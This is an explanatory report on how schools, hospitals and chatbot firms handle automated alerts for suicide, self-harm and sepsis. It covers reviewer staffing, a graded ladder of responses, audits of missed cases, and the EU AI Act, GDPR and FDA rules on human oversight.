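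An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, without monitoring, 100 students in danger would write about it on a school laptop, and 20 of them would get help as a result, perhaps because a friend read a message and told a teacher. Monitoring catches half of the other 80. The table assumes that every student caught gets help and that students who stop writing get none.

| | Students who still write | Students who get help |
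|---|---:|---:|
| No monitoring | 100 | 20 |
| Monitoring, nobody changes behaviour | 100 | 60 |
| Monitoring, a third stop writing | 67 | 40 |
| Monitoring, two thirds stop writing | 33 | 20 |

With these figures, monitoring still helps unless about two thirds of the students go silent. That threshold is lower if the software catches fewer students or if an alert leads to punishment instead of help. The students who go silent may also be those with the most to lose from exposure, such as gay teenagers with hostile parents.

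Privacy failures could make students more likely to stay silent. When The Seattle Times and the AP asked the Vancouver district for records about its monitoring, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents. According to Newsday, anyone with the link could read the files without a password. A student who heard about this would have good reason to write elsewhere, even if she trusted her counsellor.

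Explaining the rules to people may reduce the damage. Phillips tells students their chats are confidential until they can't be, and Sonar's coaches told testers during the conversation that they were contacting someone. ChatGPT warns the user before it notifies anyone. People can then decide what to reveal. Some will reveal less, but those who confide are less likely to feel betrayed when an adult calls.

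A school can't tell from its alerts alone whether students have stopped writing about self-harm where it can see. If the number of self-harm alerts falls by half, fewer students may be in danger, or the same number may be in danger but writing on their own phones. To tell the difference, the school could survey students anonymously about whether they have had suicidal thoughts, whom they told, and whether monitoring affected what they wrote.

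## Rules for acting on an alert

Before the first alert arrives, an institution needs to decide who looks at alerts, how quickly, and what they may do about them. The table lists eight steps and the support for each.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Test the system silently at the site | Strong: one sepsis model needed thresholds from 14 to 37 to catch the same share of cases in four health systems |
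| Name a reviewer with time, training and the power to cancel | Moderate: Allegheny hotline staff caught many wrong scores, but how much time to allow is a judgement |
| Show the alert's reasons, its local PPV and any missing data | Mixed: explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model |
| Contact the person before doing anything coercive | Moderate: patients' own answers predict attempts better than records do, and detention can do harm |
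| Require stronger evidence for stronger action | Arithmetic, plus judgements about harm and benefit |
| Set a default for when no reviewer answers | Judgement |
| Record every decision and the reason for it | Judgement |
| Give the flagged person a way to object | Judgement, with some backing in law |

### Testing the reviewers too

Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. A silent test measures the tool's PPV and alert count at the hospital, but it doesn't show how well the reviewers will do. To measure that, the hospital can give reviewers the records as they stood when each alert would have arrived, once the prediction period is over. Reviewers shouldn't practise on live alerts during a silent test, because anyone who saw a patient in danger would have to act.

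At a PPV of 4.8%, 1,000 past alerts include about 48 true ones. If reviewers keep 80% of those, the hospital can estimate their sensitivity to within about 11 percentage points. Reviewing the alerts takes 250 hours at 15 minutes each and provides the kind of evidence about oversight that Green wants from public agencies. The test will understate reviewers' accuracy if they would normally phone the patient.

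A small pilot can follow. GGzE, a Dutch mental health provider, plans one for its suicide model, with evaluations at several stages, according to Hummel and colleagues. The model will only add to existing suicide prevention policy, and clinicians will remain fully responsible for decisions. This arrangement is reasonable if clinicians also get the time to make those decisions.

### How much time reviewers need

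Each alert needs a named person on duty and a named deputy. If an alert goes to a whole team, everyone may assume that someone else is handling it.

Reviewers also need slack. If alerts arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review starts:

average wait = average review time × b ÷ (1 − b)

Here b is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The table applies the formula to one reviewer who takes an average of 15 minutes per alert.

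| Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 50% | 15 minutes |
| 3 | 75% | 45 minutes |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2 hours 15 minutes |

Reviewers need idle time to answer sepsis alerts quickly. Cutting a reviewer's post or lowering the alert threshold because the reviewer is idle for half the shift may slow those answers. A suicide prevention service with two weeks to make contact can keep its reviewers much busier.

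When a reviewer cancels an alert, it should close for everyone who received it, and nobody else should be able to start a response from the original message. In Baltimore County, armed police responded to a false gun alert even though reviewers had cancelled it.

If the reviewer hasn't answered by the deadline, the alert should go to the deputy. If the deputy doesn't answer either, the default should be the strongest response that is safe without review. That means sending a nurse to the bedside on a ward, or showing crisis information on the screen in a chatbot. Police should never be sent just because no reviewer answered. A school with nobody on call at night should tell families so, because parents may otherwise assume that someone is watching.

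### What to put in the alert

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) recommends that decision support software show clinicians which inputs it requires, how its developers tested it, and which of the patient's data are missing or unexpected. The agency also warns against information overload and suggests putting the facts most important to the decision first.

An alert from the invented suicide-risk system might read: "This patient is in the top 5% for predicted risk. At this clinic, about 1 in 21 people with this alert attempted suicide within 90 days. The main reasons for the alert are two emergency visits in March and a new diagnosis of depression. No questionnaire result is on file."

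"Ten times the average risk" and "a 4.8% risk" describe the same patient, but the first sounds far more alarming. A team in Catalonia plans to show both kinds of figure, comparing each patient with people of the same age and sex. *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care* (López-Fernández, Rodríguez Valderas and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which clinicians, caregivers and people with experience of suicidal distress are helping to shape.

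### A ladder of responses

Under the action threshold formula, a more harmful action needs stronger evidence. The responses below are ordered by that rule, but the exact position of each is a judgement.

| Response | Least evidence needed | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|
| Show the person a helpline number | Any flag | Software |
| Check a hospital patient at the bedside | An alert | Ward nurse |
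| Phone or talk to the person | An alert that a reviewer has kept | Reviewer, or a clinician who knows the person |
| Make a full assessment or change treatment | Something learned from the person or an examination | Clinician |
| Tell relatives without the person's consent | Signs of current danger in what the person says or does | Clinician, after trying to get consent |
| Send police or detain the person | Specific signs of immediate danger, after trying to reach the person | Those whom the law authorises, on a clinician's advice where possible |

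Only the first two actions, showing a helpline number and checking the patient at the bedside, can go ahead before anyone has reviewed the alert. The helpline number appears on the person's own screen, so nobody else learns of the alert, no label enters a record, and someone in danger gets the number at once. If the alert is wrong, the person loses a few seconds. The bedside check is safe because the nurse who makes it is also the reviewer.

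This reasoning doesn't extend to every automated message. The online skills programme in Simon's trial was also inexpensive and well meant, but the patients offered it harmed themselves more often. A single helpline notice is a much smaller intervention than a programme of messages, but a company that shows millions of them should still check whether people use the number or stop writing.

A score alone doesn't justify the actions in the bottom two rows. Even after a favourable review, the PPV in the worked example was too low to justify forced admission, and a conversation with the person is the most likely source of the missing evidence. The rule needs an exception for someone who can't be reached. If a student writes that she has just taken an overdose and doesn't answer the phone, the school should call an ambulance, because her statement is enough evidence to act on with or without the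 software.

The Catalan project would use the first steps of such a ladder in emergency departments. For patients who come in for other reasons, an alert would prompt a short validated questionnaire, and a clinician would assess those who answer positively. The team is developing its models on almost 3 million visits and expects to publish the main results in spring 2027. It won't test the system in live care at this stage.

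Its first step is open to Goklish and colleagues' objection to questioning only flagged patients. López-Fernández and colleagues cite studies in which 4.6% to 11.6% of adults attending for non-psychiatric reasons reported suicidal thoughts when staff asked, which is 46 to 116 of every 1,000 such patients. If a model flagged 50 of those 1,000, staff who questioned only flagged patients could find at most 50 people with suicidal thoughts, and in practice far fewer. The project's answer is that emergency departments struggle to question everyone and to respond to everyone who reports suicidal thoughts. Where that is true, questioning flagged patients is better than questioning nobody, but a department that already questions everyone should not start questioning fewer patients because it has bought a model.

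### Records and objections

The record of each alert should show when it arrived, who reviewed it, what they looked at, what they decided and why. The law firm DLA Piper advises institutions to record and analyse overrides, and to use patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring, training and the model itself. Reviewers should also give a reason when they accept an alert, because a tired reviewer has an incentive to accept if only dismissals require typing.

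Alerts should expire. If "previous suicide alert" stays in the chart, later clinicians may read it as a finding about the patient, and a retrained model may use it as an input.

A flagged person should be able to learn what the alert relied on, correct mistakes, and ask someone who wasn't involved to review it. Often only the patient knows that an overdose in her record was an accident, or that a "missed" appointment took place at another clinic. An objection need not delay a bedside check, but staff should hear it before doing anything coercive unless the danger is immediate. In a school, the student should also be able to object to what staff plan to tell her parents.

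The same route should be open to people with no alert. A patient who asks for help and is told that his score is low needs a way to insist on an assessment. For patients who have self-harmed, NICE's advice against using prediction models rules out refusing an assessment because of a low score.

### Auditing both kinds of error

Checking a sample of alerts for false positives takes fairly little work. In the worked example, a random 1,000 of the 5,225 alerts would place the PPV between roughly 3.5% and 6.1%. The institution should also sample the alerts that reviewers dismissed. In the favourable case, 1,000 dismissed alerts would include about 11 people who went on to have the event. When staff acted on an alert, auditors should ask whether the person needed help at the time, because a prevented event does not appear in the outcome data.

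False negatives are much harder to audit. In the worked example, 250 of the 94,775 unflagged people (0.26%) have the event. A random audit of 1,000 unflagged people would find two or three of them on average, and about one audit in 14 would find none. An institution that found none could easily take the result as proof that its system misses nobody.

The table shows what audits of different sizes could establish if they found about the expected number of events. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the sensitivity column assumes the institution already knows of the 250 true alerts.

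| Unflagged people audited | Events found | Missed events in the whole group | Sensitivity | Staff time at 15 minutes each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 3 | 60–830 | 23–81% | 250 hours |
| 5,000 | 13 | 130–420 | 37–66% | 1,250 hours |
| 20,000 | 53 | 190–330 | 43–57% | 5,000 hours |

An audit of 5,000 would take about as long as reviewing every alert for a year, and it still would not show whether the system catches one third or two thirds of events.

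The institution can search death records, emergency visits and incident reports for everyone who had the event, then check who had an alert. This is more efficient than reading a random sample of charts, since reading 500 takes 125 hours. But the search can't find unrecorded events, so a random sample is still useful, mainly for finding faults such as a clinic whose data never reach the model.

Auditors can also sample more heavily where they expect misses. Suppose 100 of the 250 missed events are among the 5,000 people just below the threshold. An audit of 1,000 of those people would find about 20 missed events. The auditors would also need a sample from everyone else, and would have to weight the two samples by the size of each group. López-Fernández and colleagues built their research dataset in a similar way, taking everyone with recorded suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a weighted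 random sample of the rest.

Sepsis is common enough that a simple random audit of unflagged hospital visits can find missed cases. At the thresholds Wong and colleagues used, 1,000 unflagged visits would include about 8 to 30 sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

### When to retune a system or switch it off

The institution should write down its limits before launch, when nobody has a reputation to defend, and those limits must allow for chance. The system in the worked example would raise about 435 alerts a month. About 21 of them would be true, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 12 to 30, so a fall of a third in one month is weak evidence that the model has got worse. The total number of alerts is a more sensitive signal. A monthly total below about 395 or above about 475 suggests that the patients, the data or the software have changed. Staff can check for missing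 inputs every day.

The remedy depends on the fault:

- If reviewers can't keep up, the institution should add reviewers or raise the threshold.
- If the ranking is still good but the percentages are wrong, the developers should recalibrate the model.
- If the ranking has worsened, and successful treatment doesn't explain it, they should retrain the model. GGzE plans to retrain every year. Each new version needs its own silent test and a new local PPV.
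- If a key input fails, if the risk among people whose alerts reviewers keep no longer justifies even a phone call, or if a comparison shows that alerts do harm, the institution should switch the system off.

Switching off the alert system is also risky, because staff who rely on alerts may be less watchful without them. They need to know immediately that the system is off and which checks replace it.

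### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will impose duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside assessment. They also include uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients. Annex III does not name software that scans students' or chatbot users' messages for self-harm.

The European Commission's *Article 14* applies to the design of high-risk systems. The supplier must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

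The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the institution that uses the system. It must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use endangers people
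- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them

Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that installs a sepsis model in 2027 could therefore use it for years without either article applying.

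Two changes in the Omnibus matter sooner. Institutions must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the original duty was to ensure it. Institutions using high-risk systems gain a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An audit that compares missed events between groups may need this legal basis.

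Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions that a law authorises, with tighter limits on the use of health data. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

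Under Article 22 of the GDPR, sending the police would almost certainly count as a significant effect, but showing a helpline number probably would not. Adding a reviewer doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a clinic whose reviewer approves every alert may be making automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so institutions should check the current text.

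### What US rules require

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so doesn't rely mainly on the software. In nonbinding guidance from January 2026, the FDA considers software for urgent decisions to fail this condition, because the health professional is unlikely to have time for this review.

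The FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician, and software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration. Manufacturers of such software must follow the rules for medical devices even when a clinician is expected to check the output.

Suicide-risk scores are harder to classify. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a briefing for industry, contrasts two heart-risk calculators. The first predicts future heart problems from familiar measurements, and FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against it, provided it meets the other conditions. The second predicts an event within 24 hours and remains a regulated device. A 90-day suicide score resembles the first, but an alert to assess a patient before they leave the building looks more like the second. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways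 from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticises FDA for not explaining when a decision becomes "time critical".

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals set up formal oversight of their AI tools, monitor them after launch, assess them for bias, train staff and report safety problems confidentially.

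### What the rules leave open

Reviewer workload is the largest gap in the rules. Article 26 requires "necessary support" for reviewers but sets no limit on alerts per hour and no minimum time per alert. A hospital could name a well-trained nurse with full authority to cancel alerts, give her 30 seconds for each one, and argue that it had complied. The European Commission must issue guidelines on both articles and could address workload there.

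*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines a related weakness in the Act, which requires suppliers to enable awareness of automation bias. Awareness is difficult to enforce, and it doesn't give a reviewer more time or an independent source of information.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum PPV, specifies what should happen when no reviewer answers, or requires an audit of unflagged people. Article 14 requires two qualified people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, but it has no such rule for an alert that could lead to detention.

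The FDA's guidance covers software for health professionals, so it gives little direction to a school where the principal opens the alerts. Software that makes medical recommendations to patients or caregivers counts as a device, but the agency leaves the details to other policies, some of which exempt low-risk products from enforcement. For now, schools and chatbot companies largely decide for themselves who reviews an alert, how quickly, and how much power the reviewer has to stop the response.
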